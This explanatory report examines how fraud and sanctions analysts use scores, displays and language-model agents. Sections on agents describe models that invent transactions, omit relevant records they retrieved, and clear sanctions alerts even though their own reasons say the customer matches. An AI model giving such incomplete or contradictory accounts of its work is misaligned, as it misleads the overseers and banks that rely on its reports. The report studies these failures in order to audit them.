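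In the radiology experiment *Who Goes First?* (2022), professionals who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They had apparently become attached to their first answers. In fraud review, the same reaction could lead analysts to escalate fewer doubtful orders.

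Suppose an analyst and a model disagree on 20 orders, and the model is right on 12 of them. An analyst who always defers to the model gets those 12 right, while one who never defers gets the other 8 right. A design that only makes the analyst defer less often would therefore lead to worse decisions. The same design would help if the analyst were right on 12 of the 20, which is plausible in a review band, where the model is at its weakest.

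A firm that records analysts' initial judgments can check this by counting how often they switch from right to wrong and from wrong to right, as Rosbach and colleagues did. The count will be incomplete because the firm will rarely learn whether a declined order was fraudulent.

The evidence is mixed on whether reviews take longer when people decide before seeing the AI's answer. Giving a provisional answer did not lengthen the radiology task, but *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) cites research in which people decided faster when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Analysts who decide before seeing the score might also lose the time that the score saved at the merchant.

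### A category in place of a number

A screen can show only whether a score is above or below a threshold, instead of the score itself, such as 63. This gives people less information, but they may use it better. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested the idea in a randomised trial that 149 loan specialists completed. Each decided on 50 past loan applications, ten with each of five screens. The AI's score, from 0 to 100, estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time.

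| Screen | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and exact score | 70% |
| Application and "above or below 30" | 69% |
| Application and "above or below 50" | 74% |
| Application and "above or below 70" | 67% |

The threshold of 50 beat the exact score by 4 points and cut decision time by about 7%, or 3 seconds an application. The other thresholds did no better than showing no score.

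Specialists earned the same bonus for every correct decision, so a person who knew only the score should have approved applicants above 50 and refused the rest. A "yes" at that threshold therefore means the score alone favours approval. A threshold of 30 would give a "yes" to many applicants who will probably default, while a threshold of 70 would give a "no" to many who will probably repay. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best single threshold is approximately the one a person would use knowing only the score.

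The category worked because the specialists had been giving the score too little weight. An applicant with a score of 51 got the same "yes" as one with 95, so specialists gave the weaker score more weight and followed the AI more often. In this trial, that was the right choice on average because the AI had every detail that the specialists had. Following it every time would have made 82% of decisions correct, eight percentage points more than with the best screen. The trial therefore supports using categories to reduce underreliance, but analysts who already follow wrong scores could do worse with them.

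Errors in fraud review also have unequal costs, so the risk category should change at the break-even chance of fraud, about 21% at the merchant, rather than at 50%. Labeling every order in the review band "medium risk" would give the analyst no new information, because only orders in that band reach the queue.

Category labels are riskier when the analyst knows something that the model does not. Suppose an order has a 25% chance of fraud, orders above the threshold average 40%, and the analyst finds a fact that halves the odds of fraud. If the analyst sees the 25% figure, the chance falls to 14%, and the analyst should approve the order. If the analyst sees only the label, the estimate starts at the 40% average and falls to 25%, and the analyst declines a customer who should have been approved.

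The trial also varied whether specialists gave an estimate before they saw the score, and whether the score or the application came first. Neither change systematically affected their decisions. This is only mild evidence against deciding first as a general remedy, because only about a tenth of cases used each of the less common arrangements.

### Similar past cases with their outcomes

Another approach shows the analyst how similar cases turned out. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) built a screen that plots an alert among the most similar past cases. More similar cases appear closer together, and colour shows whether each case was fraudulent. If most of the cases closest to the alert were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt it.

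The software needs a definition of similarity. Payments of $9,990 and $10,010 may be almost identical in the data, but a model with a rule at $10,000 may treat them quite differently. The researchers therefore also compared cases by their SHAP values, so that cases count as similar if the model scored them for similar reasons.

They tested the method with simulated users, who judged an alert by the share of its neighbours that were fraudulent, with closer neighbours counting for more:

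estimated chance of fraud = sum of 1/d over fraudulent neighbours ÷ sum of 1/d over all neighbours

Here d is the distance from the alert. If a fraudulent case is at distance 1 and legitimate ones are at distances 2 and 4, the estimate is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. A user who ignored distance would estimate 33%.

On fraud data from a major Dutch bank, these estimates mostly ranked alerts better than the model's confidence did, typically once the screen showed at least 20 neighbours. Measuring similarity by SHAP values gave the best results. On one of the three other datasets, which covered people's incomes, the estimates were worse on average than the model's confidence. Users who ignored distance did worst on every dataset.

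The simulated user is a second model, which averages outcomes without error or fatigue. The test shows that neighbours contain useful information about an alert, but a person may not extract it from 20 dots in the few seconds available. Four fraud analysts at Rabobank tried the screen and rated its usefulness 5.6 out of 7. The researchers did not measure the analysts' decisions, but they expect the plot to help most in cases where an analyst has no strong intuition yet.

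Selective labels are a problem here too. If the software counts every declined order as fraud, legitimate orders that the firm declined by mistake will appear as fraud in the plot its analysts see. Weerts and colleagues recommend a separate colour for cases that nobody has verified.

### Evidence the model lacked

The Allegheny workers had information that the score did not include, while the loan specialists had none. This probably explains much of why independent judgement helped in the Allegheny study and reduced accuracy in the loan study. In fraud review, such information might come from a conversation with the customer, or from a link between the receiving account and accounts in earlier cases. A screen could show these facts separately from those already used in the model's score, so that the analyst does not count the model's inputs twice.

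The evidence also has to be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. By that standard, a line stating that four strangers paid the same new account this week is more useful than a link to the account's full statement.

Visual tools can show such links. *A Typology of Decision-Making Tasks for Visualization* (2024) describes WireVis, which groups accounts by their wire transfers and searches for patterns so that an analyst can pick out suspicious accounts. The analyst has to recognise new kinds of fraud without direct help from the tool.

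Chatzimparmpas and Dimara (2024), in *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making*, argue that most visual tools support only parts of an investigation. Money-laundering investigators have to combine alerts, transaction histories, sanctions lists, social media and legal documents by hand. A tool that only explains an alert, such as the dashboards of feature weights in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), adds to the material they have to read. The 2024 paper is a short proposal without interviews or a user test, and its account of investigators' needs comes from earlier research.

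In the system that Chatzimparmpas and Dimara propose, investigators write their criteria as rules or keywords. The AI uses these to label clients' activity, suggests new rules and points out conflicts between rules. An investigator could then trace an alert to a familiar criterion. But a model built on the investigators' own criteria may miss the same fraud they do, which would make the human check less independent.

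In the neighbouring field of crime linkage, *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) describes a tool built with Britain's National Crime Agency to find offences that the same person may have committed. Before building it, the researchers held focus groups in which analysts said they wanted automated support, a clear view of how the tool reached its predictions, and the final say. The tool ranks past crimes by their estimated chance of being linked and lets analysts compare several on one chart.

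Giving staff the final say need not lower quality. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) let bankers at a large German savings bank revise an AI's investment advice. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers received, but its average quality did not suffer. This is only weak reassurance for fraud teams, because investment advisers don't face an opponent trying to deceive them.

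No controlled study has measured how much outside evidence improves fraud analysts' decisions, but the merchant's weights can be used to estimate its potential value. If a $100 order has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, the better choice without more information is to decline it, with an expected loss of $56 (0.8 × 0.7 × $100). A call that always revealed the truth would avoid that entire loss. For an order with a 2% chance of fraud, the better choice is to approve, and the same call could save only $6. Because each call takes ten minutes, the firm should reserve calls for valuable orders near the 21% threshold, where the decision is least clear.

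### Asking for a written reason

Many firms could require analysts to type a reason when they override the model. The analyst then has to identify the evidence, and the firm gets a record. *FAA Framework* (2025), which covers card-fraud investigation, lists documenting evidence among investigators' main difficulties, so typing a reason during the review could also replace some later paperwork.

A rule that applies only to overrides makes agreement easier, and so may encourage the bias it is supposed to control. Allegheny County had a stronger rule, which required workers to get a supervisor's approval to close a case with the highest-risk label. Among cases that qualified for that label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterward, but De-Arteaga and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the approval rule from that of the score. Even with the rule,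 workers overrode the label in about a third of cases.

Asking analysts for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the machine removes the imbalance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people rely less on wrong suggestions when they must consider why the AI might be mistaken. It also notes that users tend to find the most effective of these designs frustrating. A frustrated analyst under pressure may paste the same sentence into every case. None of this evidence comes from fraud teams.

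The merchant's analysts spent about 38 seconds per order when they had the score, so spending 20 seconds on a reason would lengthen each review by about half. This would add 33 minutes per 100 orders. Prompting for a reason on a random fifth of orders, whatever the decision, would add less than 7 minutes and wouldn't make either choice easier than the other. In a review band, where the score comes without a recommendation, the 21% threshold could also define what counts as an override.

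### An illustration: one disputed payment

The following screen is an illustration with invented figures, and nobody has tested this combination of features. A British bank has held a customer's £2,400 transfer to a builder on suspicion of a scam. The customer has never paid this builder before and disputes the hold. The bank counts a missed scam as a loss of the full amount and a wrongful refusal as a loss of a tenth of it, so it should refuse payments with more than about a 9% chance of fraud.

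| Step | What the screen shows | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment, the customer's history and the customer's explanation | Records a first view: release |
| 2 | Chance of fraud: 12%. Refuse above 9% | Notes the disagreement |
| 3 | Facts not in the score: the builder's account, at the same bank, is nine days old, and four other customers paid it for the first time this week | Calls the customer, who has never met the builder |
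| 4 | On request, 20 similar payments: 5 scams, 12 genuine, 3 unverified | Leaves this closed, because the account's links are clearer evidence |
| 5 | A box for the decision and one line of reasons, required for release or refusal | Refuses: "New account, four other first-time payers" |

The screen shows the exact score beside the threshold, rather than categories like those in the lending trial, because this analyst has other evidence to combine with the score. The similar cases stay closed by default because the evidence that they help comes from simulated users. The whole sequence might take 15 minutes, most of it spent on the call. That is practical for a £2,400 payment that the bank may hold for days, but not for every $40 order.

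Suppose the pattern of new payers, together with the call, is ten times as common in scams as in genuine payments. If the model has not already counted these facts in some other form, they raise the chance of fraud from 12% to about 58%. If the builder's account had instead been six years old, with dozens of local customers who never complained, the evidence might have been ten times as common in genuine payments. The chance of fraud would have fallen to about 1%, and the analyst should have released the money even though the score was the same.

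## Language-model agents that investigate alerts

The facts that settled the disputed payment to the builder came from outside the model's score. Analysts usually have to open several systems to find such facts, and firms increasingly give that job to a language-model agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a search of past payments or a list of earlier alerts. The agent requests a record, reads the result, chooses what to request next, and finally writes a summary or a decision.

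An agent's effect on decision quality depends on how much of the decision the firm hands over to it. The agent may only gather and summarise records, may also recommend a decision, or may close alerts without a person's involvement.

### One alert under each arrangement

In this invented case, a student's account at a British bank has received £1,800 from six strangers in two days and sent £1,700 on to a new payee. Money mules' accounts often behave this way, so a rule raises an alert. The agent makes five requests and finds:

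1. **Account profile:** the account has been open for three years without complaints.
2. **Earlier alerts:** an analyst closed one last spring, after the student proved that the money came from selling used textbooks.
3. **Payment references:** four of the six mention books.
4. **Login history:** someone registered a new phone the day before the first payment.
5. **Messages from other banks:** one of the six payers has reported a scam.

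| The agent's job | What reaches the analyst | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and summarise | A summary of the five records | Decides whether to close the alert or restrict the account |
| Recommend | The summary and a proposed decision | Accepts or overrides the proposal |
| Close alerts | Nothing, unless the agent escalates | Investigates only what the agent escalates |

Suppose the agent gives too much weight to the textbooks and treats the payments as innocent. If its job is only to summarise, the analyst can still notice the scam report and restrict the account. If it also recommends closing the alert, the analyst sees the same report alongside a wrong recommendation, and automation bias may lead the analyst to accept it. If the agent closes alerts itself, nobody at the bank reads the report until another victim complains.

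Summarising an alert is hard to separate from recommending a decision, because any summary has to select and order its facts. A summary that opens with last spring's textbook sale favours closing the alert, even if it recommends nothing.

### Agents that prepare a case

Feedzai's Farol, launched in September 2026, works inside the software that a bank's analysts already use. It retrieves and summarises the data on an alert, drafts suspicious activity reports for the authorities, looks for rules that raise alerts without catching fraud, and answers questions about the software. The Paypers reports company figures that alert handling times fell by 20% and that staff can draft reports up to 12 times faster. These figures measure speed, not whether analysts reached better decisions. The design fits Feedzai's (2026) argument that autonomous systems should gather routine evidence so that analysts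 can concentrate on complex investigations.

Writing suspicious activity reports is an obvious job to give to language models because it takes so long. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by FinCEN, the US authority that receives these reports, that the last stages of preparing one take 25 to 315 minutes. The researchers first gave raw case data to general language models. The drafts were acceptable for simple cases. In complex cases, the models invented transactions and conversations even when told to add nothing, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

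They therefore divided the work. One component estimates which crimes a case may involve, and a planning agent starts specialised agents to look for signs of each. Another agent writes the draft, and a separate agent checks the amounts, dates and names in it against the source data. An investigator then edits the draft.

Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper presents the efficiency rating as a time saving of about 61%, which is just 3.06 divided by 5. By the same conversion, a draft with the lowest possible rating would count as saving 20% of an investigator's time. The evaluation collected opinions about speed and accuracy, but did not measure time or compare the finished reports or the decisions behind them.

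*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a system for detecting money mules at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, in which the language model has a smaller role. A conventional classifier scores each customer on 280 features, SHAP identifies the ten that most affected the score, and the language model turns those ten into a short written account of the warning signs. The language model doesn't request any records itself, so it mostly describes alerts rather than investigating them.

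In a month of live use, the bank's three analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts as money mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. The better choice of alerts comes from the classifier, because the language model starts writing only after the classifier has picked a customer.

The narratives could also have affected the 89%, because the analysts who read them decided which alerts were correct. A persuasive narrative might have led them to confirm some accounts wrongly, and the study reports no independent check of their decisions. Its evidence on the narratives themselves is the analysts' favourable opinion and a set of quality ratings.

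### What a summary leaves out

A summary can lead an analyst to the wrong decision even if every sentence in it is true. In the student's case, an agent could write that the account is three years old, that most of the payment references mention books, and that the bank has cleared a similar alert before. If the agent leaves out the scam report, the analyst cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing. An invented transaction is easier to catch, because the analyst can search for it and find that it does not exist.

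An agent can miss the decisive record by never requesting it, or by reading it and leaving it out of its answer. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures on 24 real cases of cryptocurrency laundering. For each case, the agent received a few known transfers and had up to 50 rounds to search the surrounding records, which contained about 5 million transfers across all the cases. It then submitted the transfers it judged to be part of the laundering. The researchers compared its answers with the labels from two earlier studies of the same cases.

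With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent's searches returned 85% of the relevant transfers in an average case, and its answer included 69% of the relevant transfers returned. In the BadgerDAO case, its searches returned all 189 relevant transfers, but its answer included only the one it had received at the start as a clue.

In the very large cases, the agent failed earlier, during the search. Its answer in the Bybit case covered only 1% of the 199,518 transfers that belonged to the case. Of the 2,085 transfers it submitted, 94% were relevant, so an analyst who checked the answer line by line would have found few mistakes.

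Some omissions were reasonable. In one case the agent left out 193 relevant transfers, but 192 of them had a value of zero. In another it excluded payments it could no longer link to the stolen money because the funds had mixed with others. But reasonable caution probably doesn't explain the differences between models. When the researchers gave four models the Bybit case, GPT-5.6 Sol encountered slightly more of the relevant transfers than GPT-6 Astra but kept less than 5% of them, while Astra kept 52%. More than 90% of the transfers each of these two models submitted were correct, so checking those transfers would not have exposed the difference.

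Fu and colleagues suggest that an agent keep a list of the branches it has not explored and record why it excluded a transfer. A fraud analyst could use a similar list of the records the agent did not open and those it opened but did not mention. In the student's case, the line "messages from other banks: opened, not used" would be enough to prompt the analyst to read those messages. The study tested only agents, so it is unknown whether investigators would read such a list.

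OCBC's narratives cannot mention a warning sign outside the ten chosen features. The bank compared three language models on 20 confirmed mule accounts, using evaluators who did not know which model had written each narrative. The model it chose scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness, meaning coverage of the signals an analyst would expect to see. Another model scored 3.30 for completeness but made more factual errors and took 20 seconds per alert, compared with 6 for the chosen model. All three sometimes exaggerated the weight of a feature, occasionally tenfold.

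Case files may also contain text written by fraudsters, so an agent should not treat everything it reads there as reliable.

### Agents that recommend a decision

An agent's recommendations are useful if they correct more errors by the fraud model than they introduce. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* tested this on 60 simulated mobile-money transactions, half of them fraudulent, that a classifier had given uncertain scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model much weaker than the best models of late 2026. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score with the five features that mattered most, the links between accounts, and the most similar past cases with their outcomes. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give written reasons.

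The classifier alone, with a cut-off at 0.5, was right in 43 of 60 cases (71.7%), and the agent in 39 (65.0%). They disagreed on eight cases, all of which the classifier flagged as fraud and the agent called legitimate. The agent corrected two of the classifier's 17 errors and introduced six new ones.

With so few disagreements, chance could explain the difference. If changes were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about 29% of the time. It is still a concern that all six new errors were missed frauds. Using the online merchant's weights, six missed frauds of $100 each would cost $1,800, while the two wrongful declines that the agent prevented would have cost $160.

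One of the six was a withdrawal of about 412,000 units of the simulated currency, through an account that had received money from nine senders. The classifier put the chance of fraud at 68%. In its explanation, the agent called this score the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. It still concluded that the transaction was legitimate, because it resembled the closest legitimate case more than the closest fraudulent one. The agent gave this argument in all eight disagreements. An analyst could follow the reasoning easily, but could not tell the six wrong answers from the two right ones by their tone.

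The agent never chose to escalate, although the classifier was unsure about every case. A firm that relies on an agent to report its own doubts may therefore have very few cases sent to its analysts. The researcher also tried replacing the agent's judgement with a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts a classifier score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The rule caught two of the agent's 21 errors and flagged no other cases. It came from the same 60 cases used to test it, so it may perform even worse on new ones.

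No analysts took part, so the test did not measure what a person would have done with the recommendations. An experienced analyst might have rejected the argument about similar cases, or accepted it because it was stated so clearly.

### Starling and Revolut

The Paypers reports that Starling, a British bank, has deployed an agent that investigates a transaction-monitoring alert, writes the record of the investigation and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. The 17-second figure is a company figure from October 2026. The agent runs inside the bank's core system, so it does not have to wait for data from separate systems.

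Starling has not disclosed how far people review the agent's decisions, so it is unclear whether the agent closes alerts itself or an analyst approves each decision afterwards. The bank has also not published the number of alerts, the share that are false, or how long investigations took before the agent was introduced. Such figures would be especially useful from Starling because the FCA fined it about £29 million in 2024 over its sanctions screening and its opening of accounts for high-risk customers. According to The Paypers, the failings included the lack of a formal method for testing its screening systems. Those failings predate the agent and are not evidence that it works badly.

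Deciding in 17 seconds is an advantage when a payment is waiting, but it leaves the agent no time to call the customer and wait for an answer. Such calls provide some of the best evidence on authorised scams. When an alert depends on a conversation, an agent working at that speed can only guess from the records or escalate.

Revolut, another financial company based in London, has gone further and compared its system with human reviewers. At a forum in Washington in May 2026, its US chief executive, Cetin Duransoy, said that AI performs "statistically significantly better than human reviews of the transactions". This spoken remark appears to be the closest thing to a company account of the comparison. American Banker's *AI beats humans at transaction monitoring, Revolut US CEO says* reports it without a sample size, a measure of performance or an explanation of how the correct decisions were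 identified.

These gaps matter because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant across millions of transactions. "Better" could mean fewer missed frauds, fewer honest customers stopped, or more agreement with some reference. If the reference was an earlier decision by staff, it could be wrong in the same cases as the reviewers.

The way Revolut divides work between AI and people could also distort a comparison. PYMNTS's *Revolut’s AI Outperforms Human Reviewers at Detecting Financial Crime* describes AI as handling the many simpler cases, while people take the higher-risk ones. People's error rate could then be higher simply because their cases are harder. A fair comparison would give both the same randomly chosen cases and check their decisions against the eventual outcomes. The public cannot check Revolut's claim, though it may well be true.

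PYMNTS also reports a figure from the vendor Nasdaq Verafin, whose early users said that its agents had cut the work of reviewing sanctions alerts by more than 80%. This too is a company figure, and it measures only the work saved. A public experiment has now examined how many genuine matches an agent clears by mistake.

### Clearing sanctions alerts

Banks check their customers against official lists of people under sanctions. The search produces many false matches, so an analyst reviews each alert and either clears it or escalates it to an investigator. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works for a Turkish bank, tested whether language models could do this review. Huyut pre-registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models.

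The test used 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 represented people on the British and EU lists, with their names as a Turkish bank might record them. Abd al-Rahman could appear as Abdurrahman, for example, and other names had typing errors or a different word order. Half of the 1,200 had a birth date that differed slightly from the one on the list. The remaining 11,000 were innocent. Some had a listed person's name but a very different birth date, some had a listed person's birth date and a similar family name, and the rest represented the general population.

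A conventional name search raised the alerts. Three open models, which a bank could run on its own computers, then judged each alert under a 291-word policy. The policy allowed the models to clear a customer only if the birth date conflicted with every date on the list, or if the name was truly different from every listed name and alias. Small errors in the date and variant spellings were not sufficient grounds. The models received each customer's record and list entry in a single request and had no tools, so the test covered only the closing decision, not evidence gathering.

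For comparison, a simple rule applied the date test exactly and escalated everyone else. The table shows the results, excluding the listed customers affected by a data error.

| | Innocent customers escalated | Reduction from the rule | Listed people wrongly cleared, of 1,097 | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 298 | | 0 | |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 206 | 31% | 21 | Treated a small date difference as a conflict |
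| qwen3.8-flash-next | 86 | 71% | 24 | Cleared an alert despite its own assessment |
| gemma-4-31b | 7 | 98% | 17 | Treated a variant of a name as a different name |

The models saved work mainly by judging whether names matched. When a customer shared a listed person's birth date and had a similar surname, the rule always escalated the alert, but a model could often tell that the surnames were different. The model that escalated the fewest innocent customers also cleared the fewest listed people by mistake. A bank therefore can't use the amount of work an agent saves to estimate how many matches it misses.

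The models looked safer than this in the original analysis. Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass if it was clearly less than 2 percentage points worse than the rule at catching listed people, and all three passed. But the program that generated the 1,200 customers had changed 21 of their birth dates enough to count as conflicts, such as from the 30th of a month to the 18th, when it was supposed to change them only slightly.

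The rule followed the policy and cleared these customers, but the analysis counted each one with an alert as a missed listed person. The models escalated nearly all of them, contrary to the policy, and the analysis counted those escalations as correct. Under this scoring, the rule's error rate was 1.8%, about the same as the models'. Without the 21 customers, the rule missed nobody and the models missed about 1.6% to 2.2%. The upper ends of the confidence intervals for the difference were 2.5 to 3.2 points, so none of the models passed.

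Huyut found the mistake because a rule that applies the date test exactly should never have missed a listed person whose date did not conflict. A bank that tests an agent on its own past cases could also include such a rule, because if the rule makes errors that should be impossible, the test data is probably wrong.

The name search, which runs before the models review any alerts, failed to flag 83 of the 1,200 listed people, over three times as many as any model cleared by mistake. Better judgement at the review stage can't correct these misses, because there is no alert to review. The search found only 69% of the listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. A second search, which compares names by their numerical representations in a language model, raised this to 74%.

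The experiment is weak evidence of how often a real bank would miss a listed person, because its customers were artificial, a tenth of them were listed, and the models were of moderate size and ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Larger models may do better. No human analysts took part, so the experiment does not show whether people would have cleared fewer listed customers than the models did.

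### Checking the alerts an agent clears

Huyut concludes that people should review a sample of the alerts an agent clears in preference to those it escalates. When an agent escalates an innocent customer, an investigator looks at the case and corrects the mistake, which takes some time, but nobody looks if the agent clears a listed person. A bank that checked only escalated alerts would therefore miss the agent's most serious errors. Of the roughly 1,100 customers gemma-4-31b escalated, all but 7 were on the list, and its 17 serious errors were all among the alerts it had cleared.

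The same holds for fraud, where the equivalent error is a missed fraud. The bank may learn of some of these errors because victims complain, but a sanctioned person whom the agent cleared by mistake has no reason to complain.

Genuine matches are rare, so a small random sample of cleared alerts may contain no errors. It therefore helps to know where a particular model tends to fail, and the three models tested need different checks.

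Ordinary software can compare dates without a language model, and doing so could have prevented up to 18 of the 21 errors by deepseek-v4.1-flash. For qwen3.8-flash-next, it would help to check whether the decision matches the reasons. In 17 of its 24 errors, the model described the name as a match or variant and the date as compatible, but cleared the customer anyway. A person reading only the reasons would have found a correct analysis. Software can easily detect this contradiction, and since no model's decisions contradicted its reasons in more than 1.4% of alerts, the check would have sent at most about 100 of the 7,383 alerts to a person.

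The errors by gemma-4-31b are harder to catch automatically, because 11 of the 17 came from a wrong judgement about a name. A bank could have an analyst check every alert that the model clears on the name alone, but the model saves the most work by judging names. As a compromise, Huyut proposes that software check the date and that the model clear a name only when it is confident and the two names are not close variants in spelling. Nobody has tested this combination. The law also determines whether a bank may leave the final decision to software, and new EU rules will apply to some of these decisions from July 2027.

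### Missing measurements

Data on working systems is lacking across the field. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) examined 49 sources on language models in fraud detection, content moderation and related work, including 18 on fraud and its investigation. None of the 18 clearly reported how long one decision takes or what it costs in dollars. None reported calibration, which is whether, for example, about 80% of the cases that a model rates as 80% likely to be fraud are fraudulent.

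A firm cannot set a sensible threshold for closing alerts automatically unless the agent's probability estimates are calibrated. If the firm lets an agent close alerts that it rates as less than 2% likely to be fraud, but 6% of them are fraudulent, the firm will miss at least three times as many frauds as it planned for. It will not be able to detect this from the agent's written reasons.

Three of the 18 sources had some evidence involving reviewers or users. The first, the FAA Framework, describes a card-fraud agent that took about seven steps per case. Its developers assessed the evidence and logic in 500 investigations, but did not report the time or money spent per decision or test how well the agent withstands manipulation. The second source compared a system with human reviewers. The third was an experiment that showed 750 people different explanations of phishing warnings and measured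 how often they clicked and how much they trusted the warnings. Its findings are about the public and provide little evidence about analysts.

The survey also has weaknesses. A single researcher classified all the sources, which were mostly academic, and the collection closed in May 2026. Gabani searched specifically for fairness audits and for working systems in content moderation, but made no equally targeted search for speed and cost in fraud detection. Two other studies report speed, but neither gives a cost per decision in dollars. OCBC's chosen model took an average of 5.7 seconds to write a narrative, and the models in the sanctions test typically took 1.4 to 9.4 seconds per alert.

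Gabani proposes five questions for anyone deploying such a system: how quickly it must respond and what share of cases it will handle; what each decision costs; which outputs lead to automatic action and which to escalation; whether the evidence supports the written reasons; and how the system performs when someone tries to manipulate it. Starling's 17-second figure covers response time but not the share of cases handled. Effects on people, such as reviewers' accuracy and their reliance on the system, need separate measurement.

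A bank that already uses an agent to prepare cases could measure the agent's effect on analysts without much new equipment. It would show analysts the agent's summary for a random half of alerts and only the original records for the other half, then compare missed frauds, wrongful declines and time per case once the outcomes are known. None of the deployments described here has a published comparison of this kind.

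## Auditing decisions and feeding them back to the model

A firm can't tell whether an agent, a new screen or a different queue has improved decisions unless it knows which cases were fraudulent. It learns this weeks later for payments it approved, and usually never for payments it declined. These delays and gaps also affect the fraud model, because firms train each new version on the outcomes they have seen.

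### Which outcomes a firm sees

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe how outcomes reach a company that monitors European card payments. Each day, investigators call the cardholders behind the riskiest payments and record whether each payment was genuine. Some cardholders dispute other approved payments, often weeks later, and the company eventually records the rest as genuine. But *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their card statements.

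Waiting for outcomes also makes the training data old. Manapat (2018), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, gives the example of a model built on 31 December using payments only up to the end of October, so that disputes have about 60 days to arrive. A firm can monitor the payments themselves in the meantime, but this reveals a new fraud method only if the method changes what payments look like, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains. Criminals who imitate ordinary purchases may not change that. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) warns that a model's decisions may have gone unchecked for months by the time outcomes arrive.

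When a firm declines a payment, it can't observe whether the payment would have turned out to be fraudulent. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies this gap. The standard example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. In fraud prevention, the gap grows as a firm adds rules. *SR-Fraud* (2026) presents a language-model agent that revises its blocking rules as outcomes arrive. The agent can learn from frauds it let through, but each new rule also blocks the payments that could have shown the rule was wrong.

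### What a retrained model learns

Suppose 1,000 orders are addressed to parcel-forwarding depots and 100 of them are fraudulent. Analysts distrust these addresses and decline 600 of the orders, including 92 of the frauds. Of the 400 they approve, 8 are fraudulent. The true fraud rate is 10%, but the firm can't observe it. If the firm labels every declined order as fraud, 608 of the 1,000 count as fraudulent and the next model learns a rate of 61%. If it leaves declined orders out of the training data, the model learns a rate of 2% (8 of 400).

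A model that learned 2% will approve orders that analysts would have stopped, and the mistake will show up in disputed charges within a few months. The 61% error is harder to discover because the new model will decline most depot orders automatically. Analysts will no longer see those orders, and no outcomes will show that the model is wrong, so the analysts' distrust will become a permanent rule.

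Analysts' findings are still valuable for training, provided they are correct. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million online card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. They trained one model on the investigators' recent findings and another on older payments whose outcomes were already known, then averaged the two models' scores. The 100 cards with the highest average scores included more fraudulent ones than the 100 chosen by a single model trained on both sets of data.

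The model trained only on investigators' findings was good at picking the riskiest cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general. It had learned almost entirely from payments that already looked suspicious. A firm that retrains its model only on reviewed alerts could therefore end up with one that does well on the payments analysts review but badly on the rest.

The simulated investigators in this experiment never mislabelled a payment, so it doesn't show how much their mistakes would harm the next model. Assuming perfect labels is reasonable if someone has called the cardholder, but much less so if the label is only an online merchant's guess about an order it declined.

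Investigating only the riskiest cases can leave a model with wrong estimates even if every investigation reaches the right answer. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer whose claims have two features, each between 0 and 1. The features raise the risk of fraud equally, each with a true weight of 1. The insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted risk, and both features of that claim always equalled 1. With only such claims, the model can estimate the sum of the two weights but not each weight separately, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the evidence as well as the true ones. After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on wrong values.

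Revelas and colleagues then chose claims at random, giving each a chance of investigation proportional to its predicted risk. The estimates converged to the true weights. An insurer that can investigate one of ten claims would still usually pick one with a high predicted risk, but would sometimes pick one with a low predicted risk. The researchers chose a simple simulation to show that the problem can occur, and they have not proved that their remedy always works.

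### Estimating missing outcomes from past decisions

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method, called contraction, for comparing a model with human decision-makers when the outcomes of refused cases are unknown. It relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others.

Suppose two analysts each receive 1,000 randomly assigned orders. Analyst A declines 100 and approves 900, of which 80 prove fraudulent. Analyst B declines 200 and approves 800, of which 60 prove fraudulent. To test a model at B's level of strictness, the firm takes A's 900 approvals and removes the 100 with the highest model scores. If 35 of those were fraudulent, 45 frauds remain among 800 approvals, compared with B's 60. The firm knows the outcomes of the 100 removed orders because A approved them.

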